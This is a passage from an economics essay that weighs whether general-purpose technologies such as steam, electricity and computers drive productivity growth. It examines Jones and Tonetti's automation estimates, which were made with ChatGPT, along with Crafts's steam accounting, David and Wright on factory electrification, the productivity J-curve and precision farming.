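If the private business result is roughly right, it supports the claim that productivity growth is hard to sustain. Improving the machines of 1950 would not have been enough to sustain it, and growth continued because machines kept spreading to new tasks. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that all the great inventions since 1870 may have been necessary just to keep American income per person growing at its average of 2 percent a year.

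In an earlier model by Aghion and colleagues, automation can advance for decades without speeding up growth. In one version, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth is then steady, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third, even as people do a shrinking portion of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti's estimates are close to this pattern, with automation rates of around 2 percent a year in farming and private business since 1950 and a slight slowdown after 2000.

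For growth to continue in the model, machines have to be used in many tasks, but a milking machine and a computer count in the same way. This is therefore not evidence that growth needs general-purpose technologies.

### What farming's baseline contains

Farming has a large baseline, while the baselines for software and private business are close to zero. Farming's baseline is unlikely to reflect farm workers becoming much better at their tasks, because the official data already exclude the effect of rising education. Most of it is probably in $Z$, which Jones and Tonetti say can include better products, new varieties and changes in how well an economy uses its resources. On farms, that could mean better seeds and livestock and land moving to larger farms.

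If so, nearly half of farm TFP growth since 1950 came from sources other than the faster improvement of machines. This is roughly in line with the Minnesota series, in which higher output per acre and more land per worker contributed about equally to labor productivity growth between 1950 and 1990. The two splits measure different things, though, so the agreement is only suggestive.

The model also doesn't fully separate machines from other sources of productivity growth. It has only two inputs, capital and labor, whose shares of income add up to one, so income from farmland has to count as capital income. A better seed that raises the yield of an acre could therefore appear partly as an improvement in capital, and some of the 3.2-point lead of "machines" in farming may come from biological improvements.

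The estimates of capital-augmenting productivity leave the same question open. It rose by 2.6 percent a year in farming but fell by 1.0 percent in private business and 1.2 percent in software. A fall can be a sign of automation, because automation spreads a given amount of capital over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the rise in farming could have come from either growth in $Z$ or fast improvement in capital combined with only modest automation.

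### An automated share estimated by ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti based the automation rate on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool rather than official statistics. They had considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature instead. They asked the tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and to estimate, at intervals of about a decade, what percentage of each task was automated. The automated share is the average over all tasks. In 1950 it was less than half in farming and about a third in private business.

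In an earlier version from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in the results and warned that the numbers could change once they improved it. In the March version, they test what happens if the true automation rate was only half of ChatGPT's estimate, and they also try other elasticities.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 (main result) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
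|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least)** | | | | |
| Farming | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Software | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | −1.0 |
| Private business | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| **TFP growth lost if automation stops (at least)** | | | | |
| Farming | 22% | 28% | 39% | No figure |
| Software | 25% | 50% | 95% | No figure |
| Private business | 57% | 87% | 134% | No figure |

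Halving the automation rate almost eliminates the machines' lead in private business. Since the lead is a minimum, machines may still have improved faster than people, but the method can no longer show that they did. The loss from stopping automation can't be larger than capital's share times the lead, so the guaranteed loss in private business would fall from 87 percent of TFP growth to about 3 percent. The main result therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimates being roughly right.

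The comparison between farming and software is also sensitive to assumptions. In the main result, machines' measured lead is larger in software, but it is larger in farming if the elasticity is 0.1 or the automation rate is halved. Even in the main result, both leads are minimums, so comparing them can't establish where machines improved faster.

The estimates may be unreliable for several reasons. The published instructions define an automated task as one performed "without human involvement". A tractor pulls a plow without human muscle, but for most of its history someone had to drive it. ChatGPT could record such a task as partly automated, but the percentage was its own estimate, and no data series gives the correct one. The published instructions for the motor vehicle industry also call for "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the farming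 version.

The automated share also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If plowing, harrowing and planting count as three tasks instead of one, a tractor automates three times as many. Jones and Tonetti argue that a simple average is right in their model, because the productivity terms already absorb each task's importance. But the calculation assumes that each task machines took over had used as much labor as the average remaining task, which would be less likely if those tasks were divided more finely.

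Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, and their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), list Google's Gemini as a further check. Repetition would not reveal an error that both AI systems make every time. Historical records of actual tasks would be a better test for such errors.

The model also assumes that capital and labor are perfect substitutes within a task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions this assumption because people often work together with a machine. Coey considers the method very reasonable for measuring past automation and is mainly concerned with the forecasts Jones and Tonetti derive from it. But a farmer driving a tractor is also working with a machine, so the objection applies to the farm figures too.

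### Are tasks really hard to substitute?

The elasticity matters almost as much as the automation rate. In January, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, which implied that stopping automation would have eliminated 134 percent of private business's TFP growth, so TFP would have fallen. The change to 0.3 reduced this loss to 87 percent and nearly halved the loss in software.

Good evidence indicates that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues (2022) that puts the average estimate of the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3, and two other studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because they also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines when machines get cheaper. So 0.3 is a reasonable choice for the economy as a whole.

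The assumption that tasks are hard to substitute for one another is less secure for farming. Caunedo and Keller estimated an elasticity of 1.23 between farm machines and farm workers. This does not contradict the model, since most of that flexibility could come from moving tasks to machines. But 1.23 is then only an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, and a limit above one can't show that farm tasks are hard to substitute. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, automation accounts for more of farm growth than in the main result, and the baseline falls from 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent.

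Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of American income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 can explain this. If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 0.3, firms use about 23 percent more of it, so they spend 38 percent less on it. With an elasticity of 1.5, they would use 183 percent more and spend 41 percent more.

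The falling share is consistent with an elasticity below one but doesn't measure it precisely. Giving computers new tasks raises their share even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, as may have happened in the late 1990s. The later fall shows only that cheaper computing had a stronger effect than the new tasks.

Accounting could also distort the measurements. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that national accounts record a shop that rents computing from a cloud company as buying a service, not as using capital. This understates how much capital such firms use and makes estimates of their elasticity too low. Across the whole economy, however, the capital income missing from the users appears at the cloud companies, so the two errors roughly cancel. Cloud computing is therefore unlikely to explain the national decline.

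The definition of a computer may matter more. Jones and Tonetti draw their series from data on information processing equipment, while Bontadini and colleagues observe that the income shares of software-related assets are rising. If businesses now spend less on hardware and more on software, digital technology's overall share may have fallen less than the computer series suggests, or even risen. A rise would not rule out weak links, since automation could have caused it. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates are consistent with weak links and with too little investment in reorganizing work around the new technology.

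## Tests of steam and electricity as sources of growth

Steam and electricity allow a more direct test of whether broad technologies matter more than narrow ones, which Jones and Tonetti's method can't show. Both are old enough for their effects on growth to have risen and faded. If Helpman and Trajtenberg's model describes them well, productivity should have stalled while people prepared to use each technology, grown quickly as they adopted it, and slowed again until the next one arrived.

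### Steam in Britain

In 1830, sixty-one years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine, Britain got about 160,000 horsepower each from steam and water. By 1907 steam supplied 9.7 million horsepower and water less than 0.2 million. Crafts estimated how much this slow spread added to the growth of output per worker in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003).

The method extends growth accounting to a single technology. Steam engines raise output per worker when each worker has more steam power, and also when that power gets cheaper:

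$$\text{contribution per year} = s \times g + \frac{\text{cost saving}}{\text{GDP} \times \text{years}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of national income that steam engines earn, and $g$ is the yearly growth of horsepower per worker. Between 1870 and 1910, $s$ was 2.2 percent and $g$ was 3.9 percent, so the first term, their product, was 0.09 percentage points a year. The second term is the saving from cheaper steam power. At constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. On 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which is about 0.05 percentage points a year over forty years. Crafts made a similar estimate for railways.

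| Points added to yearly growth in British output per worker | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam did almost nothing for productivity growth during the classic Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2004) dates its peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The effect came late because early engines burned too much coal. The same work took 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 with a Watt engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 by the early twentieth. High-pressure engines needed stronger boilers, and textile mills had no economical one until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services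 used hardly any.

British output per worker grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1830 to 1860, according to *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer 2021), and steam accounted for about a quarter of that growth. Over the whole period to 1910, steam's contributions in the table add up to a gain of about 23 percent in output per worker. This is well within the 10 to 35 percent that Syverson's estimates imply for a general-purpose technology, but Syverson had a decade or two in mind. Steam's gain was spread over about eighty years, so it did not produce much of a surge in growth.

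Narrower inventions seem to have mattered more at first. Crafts and Woltjer report that cotton textiles alone accounted for about a quarter of British TFP growth between 1780 and 1860. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann pointed out that the major advances in textile machinery were originally designed for other sources of power. Like the horse-drawn reaper, they saved much labor in one industry without needing a steam engine.

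Steam contributed as much to British growth after 1870 as before, so a gap between steam and electricity did not cause the slowdown that some economists had blamed on it. Growth in industrial output per worker fell from 1.5 percent a year in 1831–71 to 0.8 percent in 1871–1911, but the part that came from investment in steam engines rose from 0.11 to 0.20 percentage points a year. Crafts and Woltjer's later estimates are even clearer evidence against the gap theory. They put steam's total contribution to growth in output per worker at 0.30 points a year in 1830–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910.

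These estimates leave out indirect benefits. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and helped manufacturers build larger factories close together, and steamships made it cheaper for countries to specialize. Crafts thinks such benefits were negligible before 1850 and possibly important afterward. If so, steam contributed more to later growth than estimated, and its overall effect came even later. The method also doesn't measure how much slower growth would have been without steam, since investors would have invested in something else, perhaps more waterwheels and canals.

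### From one shaft to many motors

Electricity took about half as long as steam to have its main effect. The economic historian Paul David made electricity's delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). An article on History News Network recounts that electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and that London and New York had generating stations by 1881. Yet *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* reports that by 1900 only 3 percent of homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

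A steam-powered factory was built around one big engine, which turned long shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, all at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine so the shafts could reach every machine. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor changed little, because the shafts, belts and building stayed in place. In a common arrangement called group drive, each of several motors turned the shafts for one group of machines.

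The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright describe what this made possible:

- Machines could stand in the order in which the work passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying materials back and forth.
- Factories could have a single story and lighter walls, which no longer had to hold up heavy shafts.
- A manager could rearrange one department without stopping the whole plant.

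All of this saved capital as well as labor. In the 1920s, capital per unit of output fell in fifteen of seventeen industry groups, after rising in every group between 1899 and 1909.

Factory owners had good reasons to wait forty years before switching to electricity. A factory designed for steam or water power was often still serviceable, and its owner would have lost money by tearing it down. Power from the grid was also expensive until 1914–17, when regional utilities with large central stations cut their real rates substantially. Strong investment conditions in the 1920s then encouraged firms to build new plants. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

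The timing closely fits Helpman and Trajtenberg's two phases. TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Farming had the smallest gain of the sectors David and Wright compare, about 14 percent over the decade compared with 76 percent in manufacturing.

But labor also became more expensive as electricity spread. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labor better, whatever powered their machines. David and Wright attribute the surge to both developments and think each reinforced the other. It is hard to separate the effect of electricity from that of wages, as it is with tractors, which also spread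 fastest when farm wages were rising.

### Yeast without a single source

David and Wright's main evidence for a common cause is that so many industries sped up at once. In the 1920s, TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already been growing exceptionally fast. This fits the broad pattern of growth that Harberger compared to yeast, rather than the scattered pattern he compared to mushrooms.

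An example shows how his diagram distinguishes the two. Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size and average TFP growth of 2 percent. If TFP grows by 2 percent in every industry, any three industries contribute 30 percent of the total. If it grows by 9 percent in three industries and falls by 1 percent in the other seven, the average is still 2 percent, but those three contribute 135 percent of the total and the other seven subtract 35 percent.

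Prado (2014), in *Yeast or mushrooms?*, applied the test to Swedish manufacturing from 1869 to 1912 and found growth closer to the uneven "mushroom" pattern. Prado argues that even growth is a reason to look for a general-purpose technology, while uneven growth is a reason to reject the idea that a few technologies spilled over into many industries. The first claim is sound as long as even growth is not taken as proof of such a technology, because unrelated improvements seem to explain most of the even growth in America.

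Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, tested whether total factor productivity (TFP) growth accelerated most in the industries that installed the most electric motors in the 1920s. Across 19 manufacturing industries, TFP growth accelerated on average by an extra 0.19 percentage points for each extra percentage point of annual growth in motor power per hour worked. This is evidence that electrification brought benefits beyond what firms paid for. The relationship disappeared in the 1930s.

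With this benefit included, electricity accounts for 0.23 percentage points, or 14 percent, of the 1.63 percent annual TFP growth in American private business during the 1920s. Crafts and Woltjer give somewhat higher figures, which also count investment in electrical equipment.

| Points added to yearly growth in American output per hour | Electricity |
|---|---|
| 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| 1919–1929, direct effects only | 0.14 |
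| 1919–1929, with spillovers | 0.37 |
| 1929–1941 | 0.20 |

Even the highest of these contributions is only about a sixth of the 2.36 percent annual growth in output per hour during the 1920s. By 1941 the contributions add up to a gain of about 8 percent.

The test could miss some of electricity's effect, though. According to the same regression, productivity growth in an industry with no growth in motor power per hour would still have sped up by 2.4 points a year. Some of that common acceleration may have come from electricity, for example if cheaper power or better ideas about factory layout helped every industry equally. It could just as well have come from higher wages, better management or the end of wartime disruption. Comparing industries can't separate these causes, because it only detects gains that differ between industries.

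### Gordon's great wave

Robert Gordon attributes America's "one big wave" of productivity growth to four clusters of "great inventions", only one of which was electricity. He estimated in 2016 that total factor productivity grew by 0.46 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.89 percent from 1920 to 1970, and 0.64 percent from 1970 to 2014. Fifty years of growth at the 1920–1970 rate multiplies productivity by about 2.5, compared with about 1.4 at the 1970–2014 rate.

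A similar wave appears in other series, but its peak falls at different dates. Bakker and colleagues, who link their figures to official data after 1948, find that TFP growth rose from 0.6 percent a year in 1909–19 to 1.6 in the 1920s, 1.9 in 1929–41 and 2.2 in 1960–73, and then fell to 0.5. Alexander Field had put the peak in the 1930s. Bakker and colleagues disagree mainly because they count the rapid rise in schooling as extra labor. Their correction also lowers TFP's share of labor productivity growth in 1899–1941 to about 60 percent, well below Solow's seven-eighths for 1909–49.

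Bakker and colleagues calculated how much each cluster contributed, which Gordon had not done. They assigned industries to the clusters, measured each industry's TFP growth, and weighted it by the industry's size. The table gives their results before adjusting for spillovers.

| Share of TFP growth, percent | 1899–1909 | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 | 1899–1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal combustion engine | 22 | 16 | 19 | 32 | 24 |
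| Electricity | 2 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Chemicals, oil and rubber | 2 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Entertainment and communication | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All other industries | 71 | 64 | 60 | 55 | 62 |

ITIF, a technology policy institute, writes that one study credits electricity and the combustion engine with 30 percent of American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. The figure apparently comes from Bakker and colleagues, whose table attributes 31 percent of TFP growth to the two technologies. It is misleading because about 17 of those points come from wholesale and retail trade, which Bakker and colleagues place under the combustion engine because Gordon regards supermarkets as one of its offshoots. Shops did benefit from trucks and cars, but they also grew larger and had better communications, so the engine is unlikely to explain all of their productivity growth. Without trade, the two technologies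 account for about 14 percent.

The economists measured 38 industries, which made up 78 percent of the private economy. ITIF considers this selection narrow and suggests that the true share is probably higher as a result. A better reason to suspect an undercount is that technologies also help industries outside their own cluster. Farming, for example, contributed 6 percent of national TFP growth over the period and 11 percent in 1929–41, more than any other industry except trade. Tractors were part of the reason, yet farming's whole contribution counts under "other industries". Moving farming to the combustion engine would raise the great inventions' share from 38 to 44 percent, and moving trade out would lower it to 21 percent. The share therefore depends heavily on how one classifies farming and trade, which both bought their engines from other industries.

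Adding estimated spillovers raises the great inventions' share to 50 percent in the 1920s and 56 percent in 1929–41. The 1929–41 figure is shaky because it relies on a weak relationship within manufacturing that disappears when the test includes the rest of the economy. Without trade, the shares would be about 42 and 30 percent.

Bakker and colleagues conclude that the great inventions were important but did not dominate. This seems fair, although a reader who accepts the 56 percent could reasonably choose a stronger word than "important". The three largest contributors over the whole period were trade, railroads and farming, none of them a new industry. In the published version, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) add that the leading sectors of Britain's industrial revolution had been more dominant, producing 65 percent of British TFP growth from 1780 to 1860, compared with 38 percent for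 the great inventions in America. Crafts and Woltjer conclude more broadly that the history of productivity can't be told as a succession of dominant general-purpose technologies.

### The same technology in other countries

If electricity alone had caused the American surge, other countries that electrified should have had one too. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, collected data on factory electricity use in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread in the early twentieth century, and the gains varied widely between economies.

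National TFP figures for the same five countries, which Crafts and Woltjer take from a standardized international dataset, also show that fast growth came at different times.

| TFP growth, percent a year | 1890–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1974 | 1974–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 2.27 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| France | 1.13 | 1.99 | 3.63 | 1.60 |
| Germany | 1.15 | 0.95 | 3.29 | 1.87 |
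| Britain | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| Japan | 0.34 | 0.81 | 4.10 | 1.59 |

Outside the United States, growth was fastest after 1950, when Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war, adopting methods that Americans already used, and moving workers off farms. Even if this growth was a delayed effect of electricity and the combustion engine, those technologies do not explain when it sped up or by how much. The explanation is whatever determined how well each country used them.

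Bakker and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the American case, crediting the country's lead in productivity to an educated workforce, heavy spending on research and strong competition, which forced weak firms to improve or close. Ford's share of the car market fell from 56 to 19 percent between 1921 and 1940 as General Motors overtook it. Britain and Germany protected more of their firms with cartels. By 1936, German factories produced 45 percent as much per hour as American ones, although both used similar techniques in many modern industries. Slightly over half of the gap came from less efficient production rather than less equipment. Education, research and competition would help a country get more out of any invention, broad or narrow.

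### Is the label too loose?

The tests described so far assume that electricity was a general-purpose technology and measure its effect on growth. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested that assumption using citations to patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s. If inventors in many fields build on a technology, patents in many fields should cite it. A common index of this breadth is one minus the sum of the squared shares of citations from each field. If five fields each supply a fifth of the citations, the index is 0.8, and if one field supplies them all, it is zero. Moser and Nicholas compared electrical patents with those of other industries on several measures and rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

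This result is surprising, and the test may be at fault. Petralia (2018) points out that computers and communications also lack the characteristics the theory requires when measured by patents, while a method for recombining genetic material has them. Petralia concludes that either no technology meets the theory's criteria or the measures are unsuitable. The second seems more likely. Much of electricity's benefit came from rearranging factories, which firms could do without patenting anything, and corporate patents from the 1920s date from some forty years after the first generating stations.

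*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) makes a similar objection, and instead tests whether electrification and energy productivity (output per unit of energy) moved together over the long run in Swedish industry. They did in the broad branches that used electricity for several purposes. But a factory can save energy without saving much labor or capital, so this is better evidence that electricity had a wide range of uses than that it was important for growth.

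Field's objection, in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?*, is more basic. He considers the label loose and thinks scholars apply it after the fact. David and Wright support the concept but have a related worry. An early list by Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw ran from the waterwheel to lasers and included ways of organizing work, such as mass production. David and Wright write that "history may not have been long enough to contain this many" revolutions. They would rank some entries below others, placing Ford's assembly line under electrification.

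Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw's best reply is their purely technical definition, which anyone could have applied to the dynamo in 1890. The definition answers the charge of circular reasoning but only part of the charge of hindsight, because nobody in 1890 could have known how far electric motors would improve or how many industries would use them.

If, as this reply holds, a general-purpose technology need not raise productivity by much, Crafts's small numbers for steam do not count against its status. But then we can infer little about growth from that status. David and Wright's ranking also relies on the effects that the reply sets aside, since it places the dynamo at the top partly because of what it did to factories in the 1920s.

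### Three cases and a flexible delay

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and the delay before each had its main effect differs. Crafts estimates that steam's main effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity's about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations. A theory that allows for both delays is very hard to contradict.

Suppose a surge in growth counts as support for the theory if it starts between 20 and 100 years after a technology becomes available. With Watt's patent in 1769, the generating stations of 1881 and the microchip of 1959 as starting dates, a surge would qualify if it began between 1789 and 1869 or between 1901 and 2059. The surges of the 1920s, 1960s and 1990s all fit, but they are weak evidence for the theory because only about thirty years since 1789 fall outside these windows. To make a real prediction, its proponents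 would have to specify the delay in advance, perhaps from the age of existing factories or the price of the new equipment.

Studying many industries or countries gives researchers more cases and can show that a technology was not enough by itself. Some countries electrified without the surge in productivity growth that America had, and productivity growth sped up anyway in American industries that added few motors. Showing that a technology was unnecessary is much harder. Every rich country has electricity, so researchers cannot observe how far a century of separate inventions would have raised productivity without it.

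## Computers, software and AI in the productivity data

Computers are the third case, and the delay in their productivity gains puzzled economists at the time. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Large companies had by then been using computers for about thirty years. The gains appeared in the productivity data only in the late 1990s and early 2000s (Fortune, 2026).

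Part of the delay arises because a technology can be widely used and still be too small a part of the economy to affect national growth much. Growth accounting weights the growth of computers, like that of steam engines, by their share of national income. If that share is 1 percent and the quantity of computers grows by 20 percent a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to growth.

### The boom of 1995 to 2004

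According to Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group, American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about half that rate in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports an average of 2.1 percent since 1947. Nine years of growth at 3 percent instead of 1.5 percent leave output per hour about 14 percent higher, near the lower end of what Syverson's estimates imply for a general-purpose technology.

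As with tractors, the gain from better computers appears partly as TFP in the industry that makes them and partly as capital deepening among the businesses that buy them. If the computer industry's sales equal 2 percent of GDP and its TFP grows 12 percent a year, it adds 0.24 percentage points to national growth. If computers and software earn 4 percent of national income and their quantity grows 12 percentage points a year faster than hours worked, their use adds 0.48 percentage points.

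Growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. In 2000, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed nearly half a point of that increase to the growing use of information technology and about a quarter of a point to more efficient production of computers and chips. Together, these made up about two-thirds of the increase.

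The remaining third is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from computers in ways that growth accounting can't trace. If a retailer reorganized its warehouses around a new inventory system, for example, the gain would appear as TFP in retailing, along with the effects of better managers and larger stores. The McKinsey Global Institute concluded in 2001 that six industries, including retail and wholesale trade, accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration. It attributed much of the improvement in general merchandise retailing to Wal-Mart's management and to the competitors who copied Wal-Mart.

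The boom lasted less than ten years. John Fernald and Bing Wang of the San Francisco Fed pointed out in 2015 that productivity growth had slowed before the recession of 2007–2009, so the financial crisis can't have been the original cause of the slowdown. The boom looks like a level effect, and it was short compared with the fifty years of fast growth that Robert Gordon attributes to the great inventions.

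Farm mechanization brought its users faster and longer-lasting productivity gains than computers did. Output per unit of farm labor grew by about 4 percent a year for forty years after 1950. But farming was by then such a small share of GDP that this added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, not counting the gain from workers who moved to other jobs. During the computer boom, national productivity growth was about 1.5 points higher than it was afterward. Even if computers caused only half of that difference, their wide use more than made up for the smaller gain per user while the boom lasted.

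### Is software a management technology?

Vernon argues that the record after 2004 was disappointing because most software is not a general-purpose technology. In this account, a few talented people put the difficult part of a technology like electricity or steel into a product that other businesses can easily use. A management technique, such as the assembly line, has no such product, so each company has to work out for itself how to apply it, and most fail. The public benefits only after the few successful companies have taken over much of the market.

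Vernon argues that software belongs with the assembly line because a computer has no tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by watching and practicing. A person told to put peanut butter on bread knows to open the jar first, but a conventional program has to be given every step. Before a company can automate its work, it has to describe that work in far more detail than its employees needed, and the description rarely fits another company.

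Vernon's example of what such work can achieve comes from 1916 and involves no computers. Many of the 35 departments in the Pullman Company's railroad car factory depended on one brass works. Seven managers there tried to handle orders from the whole plant, while workers from other departments came in to pester the staff for parts. Pullman made every department submit detailed forms and replaced the seven managers with 47 clerks who turned the forms into a schedule. The cost of a railroad car fell by many times what the clerks cost, because the brass works had been delaying the rest of the factory.

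Ready-made software seldom addresses that kind of bottleneck. Companies buy it for tasks they have in common, such as accounting or email, which usually don't limit their output. The larger gains go to companies that build software around their main business, but they take a long time to grow. Amazon, founded in 1994, still had less than 10 percent of American retail sales in 2020. If a company like that needs half as many labor hours per sale as its competitors, gaining a tenth of the market raises the sector's output per hour by about 5 percent, or 0.2 percent a year over 26 years.

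This plausibly explains why the gains are slow, but software still meets the three usual criteria for a general-purpose technology: wide use, further invention by users and continuing improvement. Vernon's own examples support the last two. Wal-Mart built a system that lets suppliers see the stock in its stores, and programmers have learned to reuse code and to build in smaller pieces.

Vernon's contrast with older technologies is also doubtful. Steam and electricity took decades to have their main effects, and companies had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas in Vernon's account general-purpose technologies "spread like wildfire". Software seems to be a general-purpose technology that needs an unusual amount of complementary innovation, much of which each company has to pay for separately.

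The argument from tacit knowledge has weakened since Vernon made it. Current AI models can follow loosely worded instructions and write the detailed code themselves. Vernon thought tools that let non-programmers write software would need something like this ability before they could affect national TFP. Even when code is easier to produce, a company still has to decide how to reorganize its work.

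### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain the delay differently, arguing that the statistics miss much of what companies produce while they prepare to use a new technology. The national accounts count a new office building as output, but when a company pays a team to redesign its procedures, they record the hours and usually no output, even though the company expects to benefit from the redesign for years. Measured productivity falls at first and rises later, following a J-shaped curve.

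A hypothetical economy of 100 workers, who each produce one unit of goods a year, illustrates both halves of the curve. Five of them spend three years retraining colleagues and reorganizing the work around new software. This creates know-how worth 15 units of goods, which then yields 3 extra units a year.

| | Workers making goods | Workers reorganizing | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with the reorganization counted |
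|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Afterward | 100 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Measured output per worker falls by 5 percent and then jumps by 8 percent. The final gain of 3 percent in output per worker is real. But it comes from earlier investment, and a full account would count the know-how as an input worth 3 units a year. TFP would then be unchanged throughout, while the official measure would show a fall followed by a rise to 3 percent above its starting point. (The example assumes that know-how never wears out.)

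The same reasoning works with growth rates. If $Y$ is measured output and $X$ is measured input, then

$$g_{TFP}^{\text{true}} - g_{TFP}^{\text{measured}} = s_I\,(g_I - g_Y) - s_U\,(g_U - g_X)$$

Here $I$ is unmeasured investment and $U$ is the stock of unmeasured capital it builds up. $s_I$ is the share of unmeasured investment in all output, and $s_U$ is the share of unmeasured capital in all inputs. Early on, unmeasured investment grows quickly and the stock is small. If $s_I$ is 2 percent, $s_U$ is 0.5 percent, $I$ and $U$ both grow by 30 percent a year, and measured output and input grow by 3 and 2 percent, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.4 points a year. Later, unmeasured investment grows no faster than output, but the stock still grows faster than measured input. If the stock makes up 4 percent of inputs and grows by 10 percent a year, official figures overstate TFP growth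 by about 0.3 points.

Unmeasured investment therefore distorts measured TFP growth only while that investment is growing at an unusual pace. If a country always spent 5 percent of its output on reorganization, and the resulting stock grew in line with other inputs, its measured TFP growth would be correct.

In the 2021 published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if it counted the unmeasured investment tied to computer hardware and software. They found a larger effect for software than for hardware. Syverson writes for the Economic Innovation Group that a technology can cause official statistics to understate productivity for well over a decade.

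A gap of that size accumulates over many years, so it doesn't necessarily explain why growth slowed after 2004. If the statistics understated growth by 0.5 percentage points a year both during the boom and after it, the slowdown would be just as large in corrected figures. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the annual understatement increased when the boom ended.

The estimate also depends on stock prices, because nobody records the investment directly. Investors tend to value a company with a lot of software at more than its recorded assets are worth, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the excess as a sign of hidden capital. Some of the excess could instead reflect investors' optimism or market power, since a dominant company might buy more software and also earn higher profits for reasons unrelated to the software.

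The J-curve can be tested if it specifies how much unmeasured investment companies are making. Without that amount, or a prediction of when the investment will pay off, it can explain both slow growth, because companies are still investing, and fast growth, because the investment has paid off. To lower measured growth by one percentage point a year for four years, unmeasured investment would have to rise by an amount equal to about 4 percent of output over that time. In the United States, that is more than a trillion dollars a year, which should show up in payrolls, consultants' fees and training budgets.

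### Software on the farm

Digital farming allows a direct comparison of software with older farm machinery. The main tools are satellite guidance that steers the tractor, yield maps that record how much each part of a field produced, and variable-rate machines that adjust seed or fertilizer as they cross the field. All have been on sale since the 1990s.

Automated steering spread quickly on large crop farms. USDA surveys found it on about 5 percent of corn land in 2001 and on more than half by 2016. In 2010–12, farmers used yield maps on roughly 40 percent of corn and soybean land and variable-rate equipment on about 30 percent. Only 27 percent of all American farms, including small and livestock farms, used any of these precision methods in 2023.

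The order of adoption fits Vernon's distinction fairly well. Guidance works as soon as the farmer installs it, whereas a yield map helps only if the farmer studies it and changes how they manage the field. Price differences may also have mattered.

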